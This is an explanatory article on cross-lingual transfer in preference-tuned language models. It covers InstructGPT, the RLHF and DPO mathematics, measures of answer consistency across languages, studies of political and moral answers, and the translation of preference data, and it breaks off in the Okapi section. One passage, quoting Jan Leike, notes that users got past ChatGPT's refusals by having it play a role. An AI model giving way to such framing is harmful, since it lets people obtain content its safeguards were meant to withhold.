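# Why RLHF-tuned models give similar answers across languages: translated preference data or shared internal representations

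## The observation and its two explanations

In preference tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it further to favour the answers that people, or an AI judge, prefer. A tuned model often gives much the same answer to a question whether it is asked in English, German or Korean. There are two main explanations. One is that developers translate the preference data, the record of which answers were preferred, so the model is trained on the same preferences in every language. The other is that the model's languages share internal representations, so preferences learned in one language also affect its answers in others.

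*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, InstructGPT, which is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 tuned on human judgements of its answers. Nearly all of the tuning data was in English, but the tuned model also followed some instructions in other languages.

### What InstructGPT did in other languages

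Ouyang and colleagues ran an automatic language classifier over the instructions in their dataset of about 110,000 datapoints, and it labelled around 96% of them English. Because the classifier makes mistakes, they estimated that the true share might be 99% or higher. So about 4,400 datapoints, or possibly 1,100 or fewer, were in other languages, spread over at least 20 that range from Spanish and French to Swahili and Tibetan. The roughly 40 contractors who supplied the judgements were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had general instructions to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, though Ouyang and colleagues report that some used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

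In one printed example, the prompt is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing exercises in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story, also in French. GPT-3 could write French, but it treated the request as a text to continue, and one writing exercise naturally follows another. Ouyang and colleagues say that GPT-3 can perform such tasks with more careful prompting, so the tuning seems to have changed when the model uses an ability it already had.

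The evidence is thin, as the paper acknowledges. It gives only a few examples and does not measure the behaviour quantitatively. It also reports that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The tuning data included some French, so the frog story does not test the model on a held-out language, meaning one that developers exclude from tuning and use only for testing.

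Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, discussed the finding a year later in a podcast interview, Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He recalled that when he asked the model in German for a summary, it understood the request but wrote the summary in English. Leike said "we don't know why" training in English had this effect, and that he would love to know the mechanism inside the model. He compared this with refusals, which OpenAI had also trained into its chatbot ChatGPT. Users could get around those by having the model play a role, so the refusal had failed to carry over to a new framing of the same request. Leike knew of no account that explained both results.

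He had put the same puzzle on Twitter, and readers of LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety is often discussed, argued over it in a thread titled *Is InstructGPT Following Instructions in Other Languages Surprising?* The person who opened the thread was not surprised, arguing that following instructions is the same task in every language, so a model that can already read and write German should be able to do it in German, much as a system that has learned to drive red cars can drive blue ones. The opening post tied this idea to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that very different learning systems will arrive at the same concepts. One respondent could not derive the prediction from Wentworth's arguments and worried that the phrase only sounded like an explanation. Another objected that changing the language changes the whole encoding of the instruction,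 and that there must be some encodings in which a model could not follow instructions. The reply was that the model was already known to be competent in German, since it could translate, and the objector largely accepted this.

The English summaries are harder to explain under the one-task view. Almost every training example paired an English instruction with an English answer. These examples fit the rules "do what the user asks" and "do what the user asks, in English" equally well, and InstructGPT's outputs often matched the second rule.

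In the same thread, Quintin Pope suggested that RLHF, the tuning method behind InstructGPT, mostly changes circuits (groups of connected units that do one job) that handle abstract concepts. He assumed that these circuits tend to be language-neutral, while other circuits still translate into and out of specific languages as before. Another reader asked whether anyone had established this, and why RLHF would then cause mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few stock answers. Pope had labeled his reply a guess, and it remained unconfirmed.

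The best objection in the thread was that being unsurprised by a result is different from knowing why it happens. One reader wrote that hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BC would have expected lightning to start fires but could not have explained how. Similarly, someone who has seen models transfer skills between languages may well expect the next case too, but a developer cannot use that expectation to predict which behaviours will transfer, or to which languages.

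### How preference tuning works

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing that contains many languages in very unequal amounts. The resulting base model can read and write a number of languages before anyone has trained it to give good answers. For example, GPT-3 is the base model of InstructGPT.

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then had contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so there are far more comparisons than prompts. Preference data consists of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which one people prefer.

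From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the judge preferred, $y_l$ the answer the judge rejected, and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the judges made.

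In the reinforcement learning step, the model that produces the answers, called the policy, writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts for which there are no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

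The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

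Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the quantity above has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

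$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is too expensive to compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but the policy and the frozen reference model, and it leads to the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

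$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad c(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all comparisons in the preference data. The quantity $c(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of DPO, and it is positive if the policy now finds the answer more likely than the reference model does.

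In an invented comparison, the prompt $x$ is "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?", the preferred answer $y_w$ is "No, the mixture gives off toxic gas", the rejected answer $y_l$ is "Yes, it cleans better", and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so $c$ is 0 for both answers, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the good answer has risen by 3 and that of the bad answer has fallen by 7. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that each comparison's influence on the model is weighted by how wrongly the policy orders the two answers, and here that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.27. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among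 the method's advantages over RLHF.

The bleach example contains no German. The loss depends only on the probabilities of two English answers, and a reward model that scores English text likewise uses no German. If the model's German answer to the same question also improves, the improvement must have come through the parameters $\theta$, which the model uses for every language. This effect, in which training in one language changes behavior in another, is called cross-lingual transfer. Shared parameters alone do not explain it, because any multilingual model has them and could in principle keep its English and German behavior largely separate within them.

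InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations as well as preferences, so its results don't show how much of the transfer came from preferences. Imitating demonstrations can produce some transfer on its own. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* that tuning a multilingual model on instructions in one language carries some instruction-following over to others. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) systematically studied tuning on English alone in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*.

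### Translated lessons or shared representations

According to the translation explanation, models give similar answers across languages because developers teach them the same preferences separately in each language. Developers translate prompts, answers or both, usually from English, and train the model on every version. The German answers then resemble the English ones because the German training data was translated from English.

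Under the shared-representation explanation, pretraining gives the model internal activation patterns that represent the same meaning in several languages and help produce the output in each. Preference tuning changes these shared patterns or how the model uses them, so training on English comparisons also changes behaviour in German, even if the model never sees a German comparison.

Both explanations have some evidence behind them. Data for RLHF is scarce outside English, a problem that *Okapi* (2023) encountered in an early project to apply RLHF to open-source models in multiple languages. Translation is an obvious remedy. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used Google Translate to translate 3,000 prompts from an English preference dataset into other languages. In support of shared representations, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation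 Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English data alone made model output less toxic in 17 languages.

The evidence from InstructGPT leans towards shared internal representations, at least for basic instruction following. Its prompts came from customers and contractors, and the paper describes no translation of the training data. But the few thousand non-English items may have helped, and transfer across languages does not by itself show which internal mechanism produced it. The InstructGPT findings also cannot be extended to later chat models, because developers often do not publish the details of their RLHF training.

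Both explanations can be true of one model. If a developer tunes a model on English comparisons and their German translations, the German data may act on representations that the English data has already changed, strengthening behaviour that had partly transferred. The relative importance of the two explanations may also vary by behaviour and language. For example, a model might follow German instructions because of its English training but need German examples before it refuses reliably in German. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in one language at a time, reports strong transfer between most languages but weaker transfer to Swahili and Telugu, where training data in the language itself brought larger gains.

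Sharing can also happen in the reward model while the policy still trains in each language. *CroCo* (2026) trained a reward model, built on a multilingual base model, on English preferences only and used it to rank a policy's own answers in many languages. DPO on those rankings improved the policy in most of the languages. As in the translation explanation, the policy learned from comparisons in each language, but the English preferences reached those languages through whatever the reward model's base shares between English and the others.

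## How similar the answers are

Uniformity is the degree to which one model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition. To test a model in German, a researcher samples its answers to a German question, then translates the question into English, samples answers to the English version, and translates those answers back into German. The model is consistent to the extent that each possible answer appears equally often in both sets. The definition allows the second set to be more varied, because translating twice adds variety.

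This definition compares a model's answers only with each other, so uniform answers can still be wrong or differ from what most German speakers think. Many studies of multilingual models measure correctness or agreement with speakers, and their results are easy to mistake for measurements of uniformity.

### Accuracy, speakers' opinions and rewording

Consistency on questions with one correct answer reveals little about preference tuning, because any model that knows the answer will give it in every language. Liu and colleagues measured consistency on a general-knowledge test that human translators had put into 14 languages. After DPO on question–answer pairs, Qwen2.5-14B's consistency score rose by 12.3 points from 68.6. Its accuracy also rose, by 7.8 points in English and 13.9 points in the other languages, and on a test like this, higher accuracy leads to more consistent answers. Questions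 about opinions, dilemmas and advice are a better test, since several answers are defensible and a model could easily give different ones in different languages.

For opinion questions, how similar a model's answers are across languages is different from how well they represent the people who speak each language. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, with the answers people gave in each country. They tested a model that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF and a set of written principles, comparing the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. They also translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. When they asked in Russian, the model's answers were still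 closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians.

Durmus and colleagues measured whose opinions the model's answers resemble, so this result does not show that the model gave the same answers in Russian as in English. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. In English, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If asking in Russian had raised the model's figure to a hypothetical 30%, the answer would have moved by almost 29 points and still been far closer to the American figure than to the Russian one.

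Answers can also change with the language without reflecting the views of its speakers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked medical professionals whether a model's medical answers should be the same in every language or adapted to each. In the United States 57% favoured adaptation, compared with 35% in Germany. Eleven open-weight models, told to answer as medical professionals, showed the opposite pattern, favouring sameness 84% of the time in English and 69% in German. The German figure happens to be close to the roughly 65% of German professionals who favoured sameness, so it would score well on a measure of similarity to speakers.

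Translating a question changes its wording as well as its language, so a model that answers differently when an English question is rephrased will probably also answer differently when it is translated into German. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) therefore measured consistency across paraphrases and across translations separately, using about 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese on topics ranging from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. Large models were fairly consistent on both measures. The researchers could compare the models with people only on English paraphrases and related English questions, because people who speak several of the languages were hard to recruit.

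### Three measures and their errors

Researchers mostly use three measures of uniformity, and they can give very different results for the same answers. In the following invented example, a model rates five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Statement | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

The item correlation shows whether the statements that get higher ratings in English also get higher ratings in German. Here it is 1. The mean score shifts by 1 point, from 0.8 to 1.8, which is a third of the scale. The agreement rate, the share of statements that get the same answer, is zero, but it becomes 60% if a researcher simplifies the ratings to "agree" or "disagree". Correlation doesn't change when every rating shifts by the same amount, so it can miss a model becoming more agreeable or more right-wing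 overall.

Two sets of answers can correlate strongly and still produce different overall scores. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested five models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. As a check, they reworded the English statements by machine-translating them into German and back. The ratings of the original and reworded statements had a correlation of 0.92 across all the models, yet the economic scores of four models changed by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, which is a weighted sum of the answers divided by 8, plus a constant. A change of 2.5 points therefore takes only about one extra point per statement, if most of the changes go in the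 same direction. Both versions were in English, so a researcher who finds a shift of this size between English and Spanish cannot assume that the language caused it.

Agreement rates depend heavily on how often a model gives each answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and counted how often each model gave the same vote in all four languages. Qwen and Grok both scored 83.3%. Qwen voted yes about half the time, and random votes at that rate would match in all four languages on about 12.5% of questions. Grok voted yes on between 6% and 17% of questions, depending on the language, and random votes at those rates would match on about 61%, nearly always with four no votes. The same score is therefore much weaker evidence of consistency across languages for Grok than for Qwen.

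Refusals also distort agreement rates. The Swiss comparison left them out, and Mistral refused 42% of the questions in Romansh. It answered yes to 82% of the rest, compared with 17% in German, but the Romansh figure comes from only about 28 answers and would fall to about 48% if refusals counted as no.

Random variation in a model's answers also makes it look less uniform than it is. Developers usually let a model sample from several possible answers, so the same prompt can produce different ones. If a model agrees with a statement 80% of the time in both English and German, it behaves identically in the two languages. But one English answer and one German answer will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). For correlations there is a standard formula:

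$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{\text{English}} \times r_{\text{German}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{English}}$ is the correlation between two runs of the same questions in English, and $r_{\text{German}}$ is the corresponding correlation in German. If both are 0.5, even a model that is perfectly consistent across languages will show a correlation of only 0.5 between English and German.

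Noise of this kind was a serious problem for Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They asked Google's Gemma models and several OpenAI models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. They then compared the share of imagined people in favour with real survey results. Resampled human survey answers correlated with each other at between 0.66 and 0.84. The models' repeated answers were less consistent, especially outside English. A model's self-consistency also predicted how well it matched human opinion better than its skill in the language did. Some of what looks like a cultural failing may therefore be noise.

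Researchers can check whether answers differ more between languages than between runs by repeating the questions in each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did this, running the questionnaire four times per language.

### Political opinions

Some studies find that models' political opinions hardly change with the language. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. They tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and kept the six that passed at least half of the tests for stability under rewording. Across all statements, answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from those in English. Answers did differ on a few issues. For example, models supported environmental protection more strongly in German,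 Spanish and Italian than in English. The models differed from each other much more often than one model differed between languages.

Consistency across languages varied more between models on the Swiss referendum questions. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found larger differences. All five of their models were on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were on the libertarian side of the social axis. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, which scored 0.31 on the social axis, compared with −3.87 in English. Its economic score also changed, from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French. Qwen-2.5's scores barely changed. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed between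 English and another language, though some of those pairs were almost tied to begin with.

One possible reason is that the official French and Spanish questionnaires differ slightly in meaning from the English one. To test this, the researchers made new translations from the English with DeepL, a machine translation system. They also paraphrased the questionnaire in all three languages, again by way of German. The table gives each model's economic score in French minus its score in English, so a positive number means the model was further right in French.

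| Model | Official French | Machine-translated French | Paraphrased French and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-4o | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 |

In French, GPT-3.5 is further right and GPT-5.2 is further left in every version of the questionnaire, so poor official translations cannot be the whole explanation. With the official questionnaires, 13 shifts between languages were robust, meaning they did not depend on a handful of statements. Twelve of these remained robust, in the same direction, with the machine translations. All but one of the 13 original shifts were also more than twice as large as their variation between runs.

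The sizes of the differences are less reliable. GPT-3.5's shift in French nearly halved with the paraphrases, and its rightward shift of 2.13 points in Spanish disappeared. A different political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but often for other models or in another direction. The results therefore support the conclusion that these models' political answers vary with language, but not that a given model is, say, two points further left in French.

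The two political studies conflict less than they seem to. Weeber and colleagues reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement, which hides a change from "agree" to "strongly agree", while the Political Compass score counts it. They also excluded models whose answers were unstable under rewording. Both studies tested GPT-3.5, one of only three models for which Weeber and colleagues found significant differences between languages on any issue.

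### Moral judgements, values and advice

Moral verdicts seem to vary more than political leanings. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They compared the models' answers with human annotators' judgements using F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. In one dataset, where speakers of each language had supplied the judgements for that language, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

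It is hard to tell from these scores how uniform the answers are. If Hindi and English speakers judge a case differently, a model that gives the same verdict in both languages must be wrong in one of them. Farid and colleagues also used datasets that apply one set of human judgements to every translation. On those datasets, a difference in scores between languages means that some of the model's answers changed, but equal scores would not show that the answers were the same, because the model could make mistakes on different questions in each language.

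The models' reasons were more alike across languages than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations written by Qwen-3.5-27B, their best performer. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties came first. This analysis covers only one model, and a human expert checked just 40 of the classifications, in English and Hindi. The models also reasoned in the language of the question, so the results cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reasoning's language, though experiments on a finished model can.

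*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents C-Voices, a much larger set of dilemmas built by researchers in Beijing. They had a model write dilemmas in Chinese based on news reports in the *People's Daily*. In each one, a person can uphold one of 12 Chinese social values, such as patriotism or integrity, or sacrifice it for some other gain. Student reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas, which the team translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, for a total of 86,400 items.

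Xu and colleagues asked four models how far they agreed with the choice that upheld the value, using a held-out set of 2,400 dilemmas for the comparison. They report these average scores for four of the languages:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.02 | 93.69 | 90.18 | 89.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.03 | 88.97 | 91.78 | 87.34 |
| LLaMA-8B | 87.53 | 88.52 | 87.02 | 81.69 |
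| Mistral-7B | 63.55 | 88.06 | 79.55 | 91.36 |

The Qwen models' scores are fairly steady across languages, while Mistral-7B gives the values far less support in Chinese than in Russian. Mistral may understand the Chinese dilemmas less well, because its developers trained it mainly on English text. Bad translation is an unlikely cause, since the Chinese dilemmas are the originals. Scores like these cannot show whether a model holds a different view in Chinese or is confused. Averages also hide differences that cancel out, so even the Qwen models could be choosing differently on many individual dilemmas.

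The same problem affects *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), a study of personal advice. Won and Hu took 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language forum and translated them into 12 other languages. Eight models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach such as mediation. The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% on average in the other languages, while the less direct approach rose from 52.0% to 57.6%.

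At least 6% or so of the choices must have changed to produce those averages. The true share could be much higher if the answers to some questions moved towards confrontation and others moved away from it.

Translation may account for part of the change. Won and Hu translated each question back into English and measured how similar it was to the original, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The average was 0.976 for Spanish but only 0.876 for Japanese. Their main findings held up when they repeated their analyses on the best translations, but those analyses compare answers written in a language with English answers from a model told to act as a native speaker. They therefore don't establish how much translation contributed to the gap between English and the other languages. The choices also can't show whether the model's internal assistant persona differs between languages, which would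 require looking at its activations.

### Whether tuning makes answers more uniform

All of these results come from fully trained models. To show that preference tuning makes answers similar across languages, researchers would need to compare a base model with its tuned version on the same questions in the same languages. If the base model's answers already agree across languages, neither translated preference data nor preferences that spread from English are needed to explain the agreement.

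Some researchers have credited tuning without making this comparison. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) concludes from 78,000 model outputs that alignment matters more than size for stability across languages. It contrasts models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini with LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models differ in developer and pretraining data as well as tuning, and any of those differences could explain the result.

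Other studies come closer. Moore and colleagues compared several base models with their tuned versions and found that the base models were generally more consistent. The tuned Llama 3 was about 60% less consistent than its base model across related questions on the same topic. However, the comparison in the paper's main text covers related questions and paraphrases, not translations. Weeber and colleagues tested two models before and after a round of DPO, but the models they call unaligned had already been instruction-tuned. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, but this does not measure how uniform the answers were.

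Liu and colleagues applied DPO to a pretrained version of Gemma 3. Its consistency rose by 6.5 points, while its accuracy rose by 1.8 points in English and 3.4 in other languages. So tuning can make answers to factual questions more uniform, though this is little evidence about opinions or refusals.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures how much the answers of base and tuned models to cultural questions change between English and a local language. The most and least consistent models were both base models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had the highest consistency score, 0.920, while the answers of OLMo-7B's base model moved the most, by an average of 3.67 points on the answer scale. Those of Aya-Expanse-8B, a tuned model, moved by only 0.49 points.

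The paper attributes Llama's high score to the base model ignoring the language of the prompt, so the score is not a sign of settled opinions. The same model was also among the worst at matching the cultures in question. Because a model that always picked option C would be perfectly uniform, any comparison with a base model has to check that the base model's answers depend on the question before treating their similarity as evidence.

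These comparisons do not establish that preference tuning makes opinions and values uniform across languages. The change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT is still the most direct evidence that tuning can make a model behave more similarly in several languages, but that evidence consists of a few examples of instruction following.

### Which behaviours are uniform and which vary

A model's general leanings vary the least between languages. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured bias in the forecasts of 17 models in six languages. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points between models in the same language, but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model, and some of that may come from the translation of the questions. Most models also stay on the same side of the political spectrum in every language that researchers have tested.

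Individual decisions vary more, including the verdict on a moral case, the strength of agreement with a statement, and whether to recommend confronting a friend. Refusals can vary too, as Mistral's did in Romansh. The amount of variation depends on the model. Recent commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude varied least on the Swiss votes. Larger models can vary more than smaller ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a test of seven open models in 14 languages in which the bigger models had more pairs of languages with significantly different political positions.

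The amount of pretraining text available in a language probably matters as well, since Hindi and Arabic had the lowest scores on the moral questions with native judgements. But French has plenty of text, and GPT-3.5's answers still moved almost five points to the right in French. Either fully translated preference data or fully shared representations should produce a smaller gap.

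## What translating preference data does

A developer who wants a model that works well in Korean can translate any or all of the prompts, answers and judgements in their English preference data. The more of these that come from English, the more closely the Korean training repeats the English training.

### Forms of translation

In an invented comparison, the prompt is "Write a text telling my boss, Minji Kim, that I'm ill today." Answer A is "Hi Minji, I'm ill, so I won't be in today. Sorry!" Answer B is "Dear Ms Kim, I regret to inform you that I am unwell and will be absent today." An American judge prefers A because B is too stiff for a text message. Developers can make Korean training data from this in several ways:

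| Method | Who writes the Korean answers | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Translate prompt and answers, keep the English ranking | A translator, working from A and B | The English answers |
| Translate the prompt only | A model, directly in Korean | The Korean answers |
| Translate the prompt, rank in English | A model, directly in Korean | English translations of the Korean answers |

If the developer translates everything and keeps the ranking, DPO makes the Korean version of A more likely relative to the Korean version of B, just as it does with the English versions. But Korean employees usually address a boss by title and use polite verb endings, so a Korean judge might well have preferred B.

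If the developer translates only the prompt, the Korean answers need not resemble A and B. A judge who speaks Korean would probably choose a polite message, and the model would then learn something different about formality from the Korean data than from the English data. This method makes answers uniform only if the judge applies the same preferences in every language.

Ranking answers by their English translations hides some of the differences that matter. Two Korean messages that differ only in the politeness of their verb endings may both become "I'm ill today" in English, so the judge has no reason to prefer either. The judge can still choose between answers that differ in content.

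An English ranking of answers loses very little in translation when the right answer is the same everywhere, as with whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. This may be why the method appears in safety training. *MPO* (2025) pairs a model's own refusal of a harmful English request with a bad answer from an existing dataset, then translates the request and both answers into other languages with Google Translate. The refusal remains the preferred answer in each language. Preferences that depend on wording transfer less well. If a judge chose an English poem because it rhymes, the translation will probably lose the rhyme but still be labeled as the preferred answer.

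Some developers change the content before translating it. *CultureGuard* (2025) rewrites English training data for a safety classifier to suit each culture, then translates it. To catch errors, it translates the results back into English and checks whether the safety label has changed. A model for labelling English text supplies the labels, so this check could miss a remark that is offensive only to speakers of the target language.

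Developers also disagree about whether a translated answer should count as good or bad. For *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. One model, Command R+, answered each prompt directly in the target language, while another, Command, answered in English and the researchers translated its answer. Their reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so the comparisons mostly trained the policy away from translated text. But Command was also the weaker multilingual model, so the two models' answers would have differed in quality even without translation.

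*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) describes a method called LIDR, which has a model translate its own English answers and treats the translations as better than what the model writes directly in the other language. That assumption is reasonable if the model is much better in English, but the method also rewards the model for sounding translated.

### One judge for every language

Developers can make answers more uniform by using one reward model to score answers in every language, without translating any of them. *CroCo* uses such a reward model, trained only on English preferences. If it scores short, casual messages higher in English, it may do the same in Korean.

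A model tuned with DPO can also act as the judge. Under DPO, a policy's implied reward for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Suppose tuning on English has raised the log-probability of one Korean answer by 4 and lowered that of another by 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the answers score 0.4 and −0.1, and the first becomes the preferred answer in a new Korean comparison. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* uses an English-tuned model as a judge in this way. The method works only if English tuning has already changed how the model rates Korean answers, so it depends on some cross-lingual transfer.

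*MAPO* (2024), a method for improving reasoning, directly rewards similarity to English. The model answers a question once in English and several times in another language. A machine translation system then scores each non-English answer by how likely the English answer is as its translation, and the higher-scoring answers are preferred in training. Ten answers give 45 possible training pairs without human labeling. If the English answer is wrong, the method rewards the same mistake in the other language.

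Tran and colleagues compared some of these approaches on a Llama 3 model by its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in English and four other European languages. The win rate was 12.27% before the extra tuning, 13.91% with LIDR's translated answers and 16.52% with the English-tuned judge. It reached 18.76% with their own method, which rewards answers whose internal activations resemble those of the English answers. Translated answers were the least effective way to transfer English preferences in this comparison, though win rates measure the quality of answers, not their uniformity across languages.

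Written principles could have a similar effect. An AI judge instructed to prefer the more honest answer can apply that instruction in any language. Anthropic used written principles as well as RLHF for the model in the GlobalOpinionQA study. A shared judge or shared principles could therefore make a model's answers similar across languages even if the developer translated no answers.

### Okapi

*Okapi* started with 52,000 English instructions from the Alpaca dataset and used an OpenAI model to generate 106,000 more. It then used ChatGPT to translate all of the instructions and their example answers into 26 languages, from German and Chinese to Telugu and Kannada.

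For each language, the researchers first trained a model to imitate the 52,000 translated Alpaca answers. This model wrote several answers to each of another 42,000 instructions. ChatGPT translated the answers into English and ranked them for correctness, coherence and naturalness. *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages*, the project's code repository, lists four ranked answers per instruction, which gives six pairwise comparisons per instruction, or about 252,000 per language. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used the remaining 64,000 instructions for reinforcement learning.

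The instructions and example answers in this data were translated from English, but the ranked answers were written in the target language, although Dang and colleagues describe the data as fully translated. ChatGPT rated the ranked answers in English translation, so its rating of how natural a Telugu answer sounded was a rating of the English version.

The researchers tested the models on science questions (ARC), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and academic subjects (MMLU), all of which ChatGPT had translated from English. They used two base models, BLOOM in all 26 languages and LLaMA in 14. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

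| Base model and test | Before tuning | Imitation only | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, ARC | 28.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| BLOOM, HellaSwag | 36.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| BLOOM, MMLU | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| LLaMA, ARC | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA, HellaSwag | 46.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA, MMLU | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 |

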